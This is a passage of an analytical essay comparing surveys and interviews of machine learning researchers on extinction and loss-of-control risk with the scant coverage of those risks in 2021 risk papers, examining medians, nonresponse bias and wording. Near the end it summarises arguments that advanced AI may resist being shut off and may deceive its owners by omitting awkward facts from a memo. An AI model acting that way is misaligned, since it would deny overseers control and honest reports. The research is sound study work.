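The best-known result comes from a question about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI). HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume that it would exist at some point and then divide 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity. At one end was "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, and at the other "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. AI Impacts reported these answers:

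| Long-run effect of HLMI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 24% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 14% |

The median of 5% means that at least half of the researchers put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or higher. People often misread it as the share of researchers who expect a disaster. If five researchers answered 0%, 0%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median would be 5%, the middle answer. Three of them would put the risk at 5% or higher, but only one (20% of the group) would think disaster more likely than not. The mean would be 15%, because the 60% answer raises it.

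The real answers were distributed similarly. AI Impacts published the figures in the top and bottom rows of the table below. The two middle rows are calculated by subtraction, using the 48% of respondents who answered 10% or more.

| Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| Above 0% but below 10% | 27% |
| From 10% to just under 50% | 39% |
| 50% or more | 9% |

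Nine percent of respondents expected disaster, in the sense of giving it at least an even chance. They account for at least 4.5 points of the 14% mean (0.09 × 50%), or about a third of it. Because the mean depends a good deal on this small, very worried group, the median is a better guide to a typical respondent's view.

An answer of 0%, which a quarter of respondents gave, is consistent with sincere scepticism. Grace suspects in the *FAQ* that many answers of 0% or 1% stand for a tiny fraction of a percent, but someone who means one in a million has about as much reason to leave the subject out of a paper as someone who means zero.

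The unfamiliarity explanation predicts this wide scatter, although experts who have thought hard about a question can also disagree. AI Impacts later reported that in the 2023 wave of the survey, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction or a similar outcome a median probability of 5%, the same as everyone else. People evidently give estimates of this size without having thought much about the subject, so some may have formed theirs on the spot.

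The wording of the question is also consistent with the scope explanation, because the probabilities are conditional on HLMI existing. A researcher might think HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing and, if it does, a 10% chance of going extremely badly. They would enter 10% in the survey, even though they put the overall probability of that outcome at 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%.

HLMI also seemed a long way off. The combined forecast in 2022 put a 50% chance on its arriving within 37 years, by 2059, if science continued without major disruption. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported a figure of 29 or 46 years, depending on how the question was put. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) revised the combined date to 2060 after small changes to the data cleaning. Weidinger's team had left out risks that depended on capabilities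 only several years away. A researcher worried about a machine that might arrive around 2060 could leave it out of a paper about GPT-3 because it seemed irrelevant, without meaning to hide the concern.

### Extinction and the failure to control AI

"Extremely bad" is vague, and might have meant extinction to one respondent and a century of mass unemployment to another. Grace later agreed that it was vague, and added two questions in 2022 that had not appeared in 2016. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The other asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. Neither question was conditional on HLMI existing.

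The median was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second. Grace concluded that respondents to the older question had not just been describing ordinary disasters in dramatic terms. That seems right, but "disempowerment" includes futures in which everyone survives, and Grace acknowledges in the *FAQ* that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. The distinction matters less here than in a study of extinction, because a permanent loss of power to machines is close to what loss of control means.

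The two medians look inconsistent, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. But different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves. Only 149 people answered the first question and 162 the second, about a fifth of the sample each.

With groups this small, chance could easily produce the difference. Most people answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few answers change. Suppose that 48% of researchers would answer 10% or more, as on the HLMI question. In a random group of 162, that share has a standard error of √(0.48 × 0.52 / 162), or about 4 percentage points. There is roughly a 30% chance that the share would be at least 2 points higher than expected, which would put at least half the group at 10% or above.

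AI Impacts also mentions a psychological explanation, the *representativeness heuristic*, by which people find a specific story more believable than a vaguer claim that includes it. Someone who reads about humans failing to control AI may picture how it would happen, but may not do so when reading about "future AI advances."

The second question is the survey's closest match to loss of control. If respondents had thought that AI might destroy us mainly through, say, terrorists using it to design a virus, we would expect a much lower median on the control question than on the general one. The control median was not much lower, but respondents may not have had a view about control before AI Impacts asked, and only 162 answered the question.

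### Important, but not more valuable to work on now

In the survey item most informative for explaining the writing gap, respondents gave ratings rather than probabilities. AI Impacts showed them Stuart Russell's passage about King Midas, which makes both the alignment and instrumental incentives arguments, and asked them to rate how important the problem was, how valuable it was to work on it today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard it was.

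The 2016 survey had included the same passage. The table combines the results that AI Impacts gave for 2022 with those of Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

| Rating of Russell's problem | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **Importance** | | |
| Not a real problem | 11% | 4% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | 14% |
| Moderately important | 31% | 24% |
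| Very important ("important" in the 2016 paper) | 34% | 37% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% |
| **Value of working on it today** | | |
| Much less than other problems | 22% | 10% |
| Less | 41% | 30% |
| The same | 28% | 33% |
| More | 7% | 19% |
| Much more | 1% | 8% |

In 2022, 58% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. Only 27% thought working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems, and 40% thought it was less valuable.

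These percentages set minimums for how many people combined the two answers in certain ways, though they don't show each person's combination. Of 100 typical respondents, 58 would call the problem at least very important, and 27 would think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Even if all 27 are among the 58, that leaves 31 who think the problem at least very important but not more valuable to work on now. Similarly, 40 would think it less valuable to work on now than other problems, and only 18 would deny that it is important. At least 22 must therefore think it at least moderately important but less valuable to work on now.

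The scope explanation predicts this even if nobody was concealing their views. A geologist can think it very important to predict the next great earthquake and still give a doctoral student a different problem, because nobody knows how to make progress on that one. Many respondents may have felt the same way about alignment. In 2022, 57% rated it harder than other problems in AI and only 14% rated it easier. Someone who believes a problem is important, hard and not especially urgent will probably write about something else, but will state that belief when asked.

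The answers on present value also count against the reputational explanation as the main cause of the silence. They were as anonymous as the answers on importance, so if most researchers had wanted to work on the problem but held back out of fear, they could safely have called the work valuable. Most did not rate it above other work. But "valuable" is ambiguous. Some respondents may have been thinking of their own careers, and someone who expects reviewers to reject alignment papers might rate the work as less valuable for that reason.

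The scope explanation also doesn't easily explain the silence of the 27% who thought this problem more valuable than others, since they can't have left it out of their papers because they thought it premature. They may have been afraid to raise it, or they may simply have worked on what they were trained for. An expert in image recognition may think alignment research more valuable but have nothing to add to it. Another 33% rated the problem as valuable as others. If the field had distributed its attention according to these ratings, alignment would have received at least as much as an average problem, but AI has so many problems that an average one doesn't get a section in most papers on the risks of large models.

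The scope explanation is harder to separate from unfamiliarity, because the question supplied the argument. A respondent who had never come across it could read the passage, find it convincing and tick "very important". The ratings of present value help a little, because the 40% who called the work less valuable had just read Russell's case for worrying. Hearing the argument would probably not have been enough to make them write about it.

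The answers also show that doubting catastrophe was different from doubting Russell's argument. Only 4% said that Russell had not identified a real problem, and another 14% said that it was real but unimportant. Yet 25% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. If the groups who answered the two questions were comparable, at least 7% of researchers thought the problem mattered but saw no chance of such an outcome. They may have expected engineers to solve the problem in time, or expected misaligned systems to do only limited damage. These researchers could have written about alignment without mentioning extinction, so their doubts about catastrophe do not explain why they published so little on it.

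### What counts as safety research

Respondents were more enthusiastic about safety research in general. When AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise it compared with the current level, 69% chose "more" or "much more", up from 49% in 2016. (Grace and colleagues originally gave the 2016 figure as 48%.) Almost all of the increase came from "much more", which rose from 14% to 33%. The share choosing "more" was 35% in both years, and "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%.

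We shouldn't read this as 69% support for research on loss of control. The question defined AI safety research as any AI-related research that aims mainly to minimise the potential risks of AI systems, rather than to make them more capable. AI Impacts gave four examples:

- making algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety and robustness
- research on long-term existential risks from AI
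- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification
- policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI

Only the second is specifically about catastrophe. A researcher who wanted banks to be able to explain why a model refused someone a loan could choose "much more" without thinking about extinction.

The Russell question gives some idea of how much the broad definition matters. Even if everyone who rated Russell's problem more valuable than others also wanted more safety research, they would make up only 27 of the 69 percentage points. The other 42 would come from people who wanted more safety research but did not rate his problem above others.

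The two questions also use different baselines. Someone who believes that safety gets 1% of the field's effort and deserves 2% wants society to double it, but can still think that most other problems deserve more. The 69% is therefore limited evidence of a gap between private concern and published work. It mostly shows that respondents didn't consider AI risk a disreputable subject, and much of that concern was already in work published in 2021, which discussed bias, privacy and misuse at length.

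### The same worry in 2016 and 2019

Two earlier surveys of the same conferences help to check whether researchers became worried only after most of the published work had appeared.

| Survey | Authors who published in | Contacted | Responses | Median for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 5% |
| 2019 | 2018 | 2,652 | 524 (20%) | 2% |
| 2022 | 2021 | about 4,271 | 738 (17%) | 5% |

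The 2022 survey was modeled closely on the 2016 one, which Grace and colleagues kept confidential and short, at 12 minutes. Their invitation did not mention the survey's content or goals. The median respondent in 2016 put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, four years before GPT-3 existed, so recent progress in language models can't be the only reason researchers gave such answers.

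In 2016, 39% of respondents also said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 33% said "a little" or "very little". A simple version of the unfamiliarity explanation, in which machine learning researchers had never considered advanced AI at all, therefore applies to a minority at most. But respondents who had thought about when HLMI would arrive had not necessarily thought about what might go wrong.

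Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) collected most of the answers to the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* that September and October. They sent out a corrected questionnaire in March 2020 because a technical error had removed some questions from the first one. They based their forecasts on 296 of the 524 responses, and most of those they excluded came from people who had skipped the forecasting questions. On the question about long-run impact, the median probability for "extremely bad" was 2% among 373 answers, including some from people who had taken part in 2016.

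Zhang and colleagues' figure might be lower because their questionnaire described a less capable machine. The 2016 and 2022 surveys defined HLMI as doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Zhang and colleagues asked most respondents about "human-level" machine intelligence, which only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A machine that still needs people for some jobs seems less likely to cause human extinction. But respondents from the 2016 survey were given the original definition, and their overall outlook did not differ significantly from that of the other respondents.

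To summarise that outlook, Zhang's team scored each outcome on a scale where "more or less neutral" was 0 and "on balance good" was 1, then averaged the scores, weighted by the probabilities respondents gave. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an average of 0.59 for 2019 and 0.52 for 2016, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). The score is too blunt to show whether fear of catastrophe had fallen. If "extremely bad" counts as −2, moving three percentage points of probability from that outcome to "neutral" raises the score by only 0.06.

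The same scoring gives about 0.29 for the 2022 means, so researchers had become noticeably less optimistic. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same as in 2016, but more respondents gave high probabilities. AI Impacts reported that the mean rose from 9% to 14%, and the share of respondents who gave 50% or more rose from 3% to 9%. Some individuals may have changed their minds, but the conferences had also grown a great deal, and newcomers may have arrived with different views.

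We can reasonably assume that concern among authors writing in 2021 was between the levels found in the earlier surveys and in the 2022 one. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome would then have been between 2% and 5%, and fewer of them would have been very worried than in 2022. Their answers to the Russell question would have supported the scope explanation at least as well as the 2022 answers did. In 2016, only 8% thought the problem more valuable to work on than others, and 63% thought it less valuable. Since 30% denied that it was important, at least 33% must have thought it at least moderately important but less valuable to work on, compared with at least 22% in 2022.

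Authors in 2021 could also have known about their colleagues' answers. According to the *FAQ*, Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, and it later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Anyone who wanted to mention human extinction in a paper on large models could have cited it as a respectable source. But many people who heard of the paper may have missed the 5% result, because the abstract leaves it out and instead covers the dates by which AI might drive trucks, write bestsellers and take over every job.

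## Checking whether the survey and the published record are comparable

In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. In the Stanford report on foundation models, the section on safety and alignment took up less than 2% of the pages. These figures suggest that researchers worried more than their publications showed, but three differences between the sources could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Most of the people AI Impacts contacted never replied. Those who did were thinking about different AI systems from the ones in the papers, and AI Impacts had explicitly mentioned human extinction to them.

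### The 83% who did not answer

Suppose we want to know how many of all the researchers AI Impacts contacted would have given at least a 10% chance. Respondents contribute 0.17 × 0.48 to that share. If *q* is the share among everyone else, the total is

0.17 × 0.48 + 0.83 × *q*

| Assumption about those who did not reply | *q* | Share of everyone contacted |
|---|---|---|
| None would give 10% or more | 0% | 8% |
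| They would do so half as often as respondents | 24% | 28% |
| They would do so as often as respondents | 48% | 48% |
| All would give 10% or more | 100% | 91% |

The top and bottom rows are hard to believe. The 8% figure requires that every worried researcher on the mailing list replied, along with only a tenth of the others. Even the 28% figure requires that worry strongly affected who replied, with 29% of worried researchers replying and 12% of the rest.

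People who start a survey can also skip questions or give up, which is called *item nonresponse*. Grace and colleagues report 559 answers to this question in 2022, or 13% of the people contacted. Using 13% instead of 17% as the response rate widens the range to between 6% and 93%.

Only 73% of those who began the 2022 survey finished it, so Katja Grace's reason for playing down dropout in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, that about 95% finished the 2023 survey, doesn't apply to 2022. The 2022 questionnaire first mentions human extinction in the third of seven blocks, and sceptics could have quit when they saw it. Some of the 179 respondents with no recorded answer may just have got bored before they reached the question. Among people who took the survey, the share answering 10% or more would fall from 48% to 36% if all 179 would have answered below 10%, and rise to 61% if all would have answered 10% or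 more.

AI Impacts tried to limit selection bias by paying people and keeping the invitation vague. It also has some evidence on how far enthusiasts could have skewed the results. In 2023, 10.3% of those asked said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. If the share was the same in 2022, and all of them gave at least a 10% chance, excluding them would lower the 48% only to 42%.

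AI Impacts also compared the people who answered in 2023 with those who didn't. Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia also replied less often than average, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting for the low response from women would probably lower the estimate of concern a little, and correcting for the low response from people with first degrees from Asia would raise it.

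A commenter on AI Impacts' Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the 2023 results pointed out that leading medical journals want response rates above 60%, and argued that unconcerned researchers had probably ignored the survey. The commenter suggested contacting fewer people and offering each more money, perhaps $100. Grace replied that AI Impacts had tried $100 and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate.

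Another commenter asked how large the bias would have to be. In 2023 some groups, such as academics compared with people in industry, were about 1.5 times as likely to respond as others. It would be surprising if opinions about risk mattered much more than that, when the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. We can apply this reasoning to 2022. If worried researchers were *m* times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share is

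0.48 / (0.48 + 0.52 × *m*)

If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to reply as unworried ones, the true share of worried researchers would be 38%. It would be 32% if they were twice as likely to reply and 24% if they were three times as likely. If the unworried were 1.5 times as likely to reply, the true share would be 58%.

The few refusals with a known reason suggest that sceptics are more likely to be missing from the surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, as he explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024). In 2024 AI Impacts let people say why they were declining. Only about twelve did, but two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from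 such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from systemic problems.

Nonresponse therefore probably makes the gap look larger than it is. The true share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more may have been between 30% and 40%. The bias would have to be much larger for the median researcher to have put the risk at zero. In that case, 55% of nonrespondents would have had to answer zero, compared with 25% of respondents.

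### How much the wording matters

The median answer was 10% for the question about humans failing to control AI, but only 5% for the broader question about extinction. AI Impacts attributed the difference to either chance or the representativeness heuristic, which can make a more specific story seem more likely.

The chance explanation looks somewhat weaker because the same thing happened in 2023 with much larger groups. The median was again 5% for the broad question (1,321 answers) and 10% for the narrow one (661 answers). But the two groups' answers were more alike than the medians suggest. In the first group, 47% gave a chance of at least 10%, compared with 51% in the second. People tend to answer 5% or 10%, so a four-point difference that took the share above half was enough to double the median. A difference that large would still arise by chance roughly one time in ten.

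Whichever explanation is right, quoting the 10% figure makes the gap look too large, because a narrower risk can't be more likely than the broader risk that includes it. The 5% figure is safer to compare with the papers.

The format of the answer can matter far more than the description of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions, asked college graduates how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reports this as a 750,000-fold difference.

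Machine learning researchers are probably not this sensitive to the format. If they were, almost nothing would be left of the concern that AI Impacts measured. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents have quantitative training and know the subject. Grace argues in the *FAQ* that someone who really thinks the probability is one in a million would type 0 or 1, and that it's hard to see how they would get to 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines also gave similar or slightly higher probabilities than the rest, although they had had more time to come across other small risks and compare them. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat "5%" as a belief that respondents already held and kept out of their papers. If another format would have produced a very different number, the unfamiliarity explanation looks more plausible.

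One question in the 2022 survey produced a much more sceptical result than the probabilities did. Grace and colleagues later published the answers on how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research:

| Answer | Share in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Almost entirely | 11% |
| To a large extent | 48% |
| Somewhat | 25% |
| Not much | 14% |
| Hardly at all | 3% |

In the survey, 59% of those asked said that people's concerns about AI were due to misunderstandings at least to a large extent. Of those asked about long-run outcomes, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad one at 10% or more. If the two groups were similar, at least 7% of researchers held both views (59 + 48 − 100). The views can be consistent, because "people" could mean the general public, as Grace and colleagues suggest, and a researcher may think that the public fears robots with red eyes while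 the real danger lies elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that many researchers were sincerely sceptical of much of the worry they heard around them. Someone who knew only this result would have expected papers to say little about loss of control.

### Machines of 2060 and models of 2021

In 2023, as in 2022, AI Impacts told respondents to assume for some questions that HLMI would exist. Dietterich objected that not every AI researcher takes this as given, and he argued that almost any result on these questions could support alarming conclusions.

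The objection is fair, but the 2022 data suggest that assuming HLMI didn't produce most of the concern. Neither of the questions about extinction included that assumption, and their medians were no lower. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked a third group about extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years. The median was still 5%, although a smaller share, 41%, gave at least a 10% chance.

A bigger problem is that respondents thought the machines they were asked about were far off, while the papers of 2021 dealt with models that already existed. The combined forecast for HLMI was 2059. When AI Impacts asked about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people, the 2022 forecast was 2164. The two milestones sound nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ by about a century. Researchers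 evidently had no settled view of when such machines would arrive, but on either wording they didn't expect them within a version or two of GPT-3.

The 2022 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029. If HLMI has a 5% chance of going extremely badly, the chance that it arrives by 2029 and goes extremely badly is roughly 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%, or 1 in 200. This calculation combines answers from different people, and it probably understates the risk, since a system could escape human control without being better than people at everything. But someone writing in 2021 about the next few years would have been comparing a risk of around that size with biased output, which they could already demonstrate.

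The gap therefore shrinks considerably for texts that covered only current or near-term models, such as the classification by Weidinger and her colleagues. It shrinks less for the Stanford report, which looked further ahead but still gave little space to safety and alignment.

### Different people, a year apart

The best-known risk papers did not come from a random sample of the people AI Impacts surveyed. The survey covered researchers who had published at two technical conferences. AI Impacts expanded it to six venues in 2023, but Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American that it still left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, including the one on fairness, accountability and transparency. Bender and her co-authors presented their paper on stochastic parrots at that conference.

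| Published work | Authors | Date | Advanced future systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford report on foundation models | More than 100 people, some of whom may have been in the survey | August 2021 | Discussed in the section on safety |
| Weidinger and colleagues' classification | 23 people, most of them at DeepMind | December 2021 | Excluded |
| *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* | A small team writing for an ethics conference | March 2021 | Not the subject |
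| NeurIPS impact statements | Authors at one of the two surveyed conferences | 2020 | Only if relevant to the author's own paper |

None of these sources matches the survey well in every respect. The impact statements come from the right kind of researcher, but their authors had the least reason to discuss advanced AI. Contributors to the Stanford report had a reason to discuss it, but we don't know how closely they resembled the researchers at the conferences.

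Mitchell also got an invitation and ignored it because it was an email from strangers asking for more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people, who have fewer emails to answer. That may well be true, but Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome.

Language researchers may have differed from machine learning researchers in general, but they don't seem to have been unusually relaxed about AI risk. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of authors at computational linguistics conferences, in which 36% of the 327 participants agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of that field took part, so nonresponse is an even bigger concern in that survey.

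Respondents answered the survey in the summer of 2022, a year or more after researchers had written most of the papers, and opinions can change noticeably in that time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, fourteen months apart, the share of respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. We can't tell how opinion changed between 2021 and 2022, because nobody ran the survey in 2021. The results from 2016 and 2019 suggest that fewer researchers were very worried before 2022, in which case the delay makes the gap between the survey and the papers look slightly too large.

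Comparing groups also doesn't show who believed what, since nobody can match the anonymous answers to AI Impacts' survey with the papers of the people who gave them. Suppose 48 of a field's 100 researchers worry about losing control of AI and 52 don't. Ten of the unworried researchers write about the risks of large models, and the other 90 people in the field work on faster optimisers and better image recognition. A survey of the whole field would find a lot of concern about losing control and the papers on risk would contain none, even though everyone who wrote about risk had written exactly what they thought. Real researchers weren't divided this neatly, but a gap between two groups can't show that any individual kept quiet. To show that, we would need both the private opinions and the papers of the same people, or their own account of why they wrote what they did.

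### Asked and unasked

The largest difference between the survey and the papers may be that AI Impacts raised the subject of extinction before respondents did. The University College London survey gives some idea of what researchers say without such a prompt. Only 3% named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues ran that survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They collected the names of people who had posted AI papers to a preprint site since the start of 2020 and emailed 99,516 of them, without offering payment. 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 completed it. They kept 4,260 responses for analysis, of which 3,718 included a written answer to the question about worries.

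The team sorted these answers by hand after trying software and finding it unhelpful. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories, which the team reduced to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. Existential risk got 3.4% of answers, or about 126 people. But the team put alignment and control in a separate category, with 4.0%, and disempowerment in another, with 1.0%. AI Impacts' questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" would have covered much of what the team split among these three categories. Between 4% and 8.4% of researchers raised at least one of the three, depending on how many answers fell into more than one.

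Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. Karanam also says that subjective judgement shaped the categories, though the overall conclusion stands. Far more people worried about malicious use, misuse and misinformation.

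The sample has its own weaknesses. O'Donovan and colleagues put the response rate at 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, while Grace puts it at 4%, roughly the share whose responses the team used. The worst-case arithmetic from the start of this section gives an even wider range for this survey than for AI Impacts'. With open answers from fewer than 4% of the people invited, the true share naming existential risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. O'Donovan and colleagues themselves assume some self-selection. Nonresponse is therefore at least as strong a reason to doubt the 3% as to doubt the 48%.

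The 48% and 3% figures could both be accurate, because the first counts everyone whose probability reached a threshold and the second counts only people who put existential risk ahead of nearly everything else.

In 2023, AI Impacts added a question that falls somewhere between the two formats, asking 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven listed scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For the spread of false information, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, the two about powerful systems with the wrong goals were in the lower half. But more than 30% of respondents had at least substantial concern about each scenario, so a third of a field can consider a risk serious even when almost nobody gives it as their first answer.

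In the London survey, answers also varied with people's expectations about the technology. About half of the respondents thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Even in this group, only around 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't think it inevitable. AI Impacts removed this difference by telling everyone to assume that HLMI would exist, which is another reason to expect higher numbers from its survey.

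The gap shrinks most when we compare papers with what researchers raised unprompted in a questionnaire, rather than with their answers to a direct question about extinction. The two then look fairly similar, with loss of control coming up occasionally in both, well behind misuse and misinformation. If concern for reputation kept such worries out of print, they should come up more often in the questionnaire, where respondents had no reviewers to please and could have written "human extinction". The comparison is imperfect, though, because a long report on risk has room for dozens of worries, not just one, and could include a danger its authors ranked fifth. The London survey also took place in 2024, when the topic was widely known, so an open question in 2021 might have drawn even fewer answers about loss of control.

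### Objections to asking at all

Some critics think AI Impacts should not ask for these probabilities at all. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism, and left unclear what the imagined systems could do or when they would exist. He thinks such vague ideas draw attention away from more urgent problems. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully, and wanted funding for research that would.

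Others object to who ran the survey. AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and regards AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns, said that some people in AI were uncomfortable with the movement's focus on existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the survey itself, which they think treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and leaves them no room to describe the risks in their own terms.

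Grace replied in the magazine that it's important to find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She said the question need not exclude other topics but "should definitely have at least one survey". On bias, she pointed to her piece on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and said that opinions within AI Impacts vary more than people think. In the *FAQ*, she concedes that the forecasts are unreliable but argues that they are still informative, because people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried.

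That reply is adequate here, because measuring a writing gap requires knowing what researchers would say about extinction, whether or not they can predict it well. Van Erven's complaint about mechanisms is harder to dismiss, because two people who both answer 10% may be imagining different events, and only one of them may be thinking of loss of control. The 2022 question about failing to control AI did name a cause, though it didn't describe how the failure would happen, and naming the cause didn't lower the answers.

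Van Erven's case also shows that we can learn little from someone's survey answers about what they would choose to publish. He answered the questions about extinction, so his numbers are presumably in the 2023 data, but he thinks the subject distracts from harms that are already happening. A researcher with that view would leave extinction out of a paper whatever number they gave in the survey, and van Erven explained why in a magazine under his own name.

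## Finding researchers' reasons in the 97 interviews

We know van Erven's reasons only because a journalist asked for them. An answer of 10% on AI Impacts' questionnaire doesn't show why the respondent chose that number or whether they had considered the question before. Gates interviewed similar people a few months before that survey. The interviews contain fewer opinions but much more of the reasoning behind them.

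### How Gates ran the interviews

Each interview was a video call of 40 to 60 minutes. According to *Interviews*, the project's index page, Gates selected 92 of the 97 people at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. Few of those invited took part, so the interviewees were not a random sample of the conferences. Of the 97, 87 were men, 38 were doctoral students and 57 worked in the United States.

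Gates (2022) described the method in a talk at Stanford, when 86 of the interviews were ready to report. The invitation left out risks from advanced AI. Gates first asked what people were most excited and most worried about in AI, then what the world would look like in 50 years or more. Gates next asked when, if ever, AI would be general enough to do a job like a chief executive's. Gates presented the two arguments for worry only after these questions, so any concern about losing control of AI that people raised earlier counts as volunteered.

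In Gates's wording, the alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", which is dangerous. The instrumental incentives argument was that such systems would have a reason to make sure "that they are not shut off or limited", which is also dangerous.

Gates illustrated both with an AI chief executive. Its owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, but nobody knows how to fully express such instructions in mathematics, so it may pursue something slightly different. It could also get its plans approved by leaving awkward facts out of a one-page memo.

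That last step is deception as defined here, which AI Impacts never asked about in its survey. The interviews therefore touch on both parts of the writing gap but don't measure them separately, since someone who accepted the second argument may have been thinking only of the off switch.

### What people worried about before hearing the arguments

Nearly everyone (95 of 97) had an answer to the question about risks. In the talk, Gates gave examples: biased algorithms, loss of privacy, surveillance, systems nobody can explain, manipulation through social media, military uses, attacks that fool a model, and misuse by companies and governments. Some worried about the field itself, including that progress might stall for decades in another "AI winter".

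Loss of control was not among these examples, and most of them would fit under a heading in Weidinger and colleagues' classification. In private, with no reviewer to object, researchers named much the same risks as the published papers. This counts against the reputational explanation, which predicts that worried people would say so when they had the chance. The evidence isn't decisive, because Gates was giving examples rather than a full count, and because people who are used to avoiding a subject might wait to see whether a stranger took it seriously before raising it.

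At least one person, David Duvenaud, raised it unprompted. When Gates asked about his worries, he said there could be "some runaway event of more powerful machines", and described this as a mainstream view among AI safety people. He was just as worried about governments, which he thought could trap humanity in a permanent dictatorship with or without AI. But he had already spent hundreds of hours on AI safety, so we can learn little from his answer about the typical conference author.

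Gates found that most interviewees hadn't thought about the world 50 years ahead, and many said the question was very difficult. Someone who has no picture of advanced AI probably isn't hiding a settled fear of it. Their silence would fit the unfamiliarity explanation, or the scope explanation if they avoided the question because it seemed too remote.

### Whether and when advanced AI would arrive

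Three-quarters of the interviewees (73 people) said during the interview that AI with very general abilities would eventually exist. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later still, while 28% gave a very wide range. Some people gave more than one answer, so the figures add up to more than 100%. About 23 people expected it within 50 years, less than a quarter of everyone Gates interviewed.

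Another 22% held throughout that such AI would never exist, most often because they couldn't see current progress leading to it. Others told Gates that human biology or creativity was special, that a machine would need a body, or that we would first have to understand the brain completely. Most of these are reasons for sincere scepticism about loss of control, because someone who thinks such AI can't exist has no reason to worry about controlling it.

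The answers were not very stable, however. Thirty people said at some point that such AI would never arrive, and nine of them also estimated when it would. Two of those estimates were under 50 years. Gates's team checked four of the nine transcripts, and in each one the person said "never" before giving an estimate. An anonymous survey question about extinction would have recorded whatever view these people held before anyone discussed it with them.

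### How people responded to the two arguments

Gates's team read the transcripts and attached labels to common responses. One person could receive several labels on the same question, so the totals for "valid" and "invalid" overlap.

| | Alignment argument | Instrumental incentives argument |
|---|---|---|
| People with any response | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |
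| Did both, at a minimum | 18 | 15 |
| Never called it valid | 40 | 36 |

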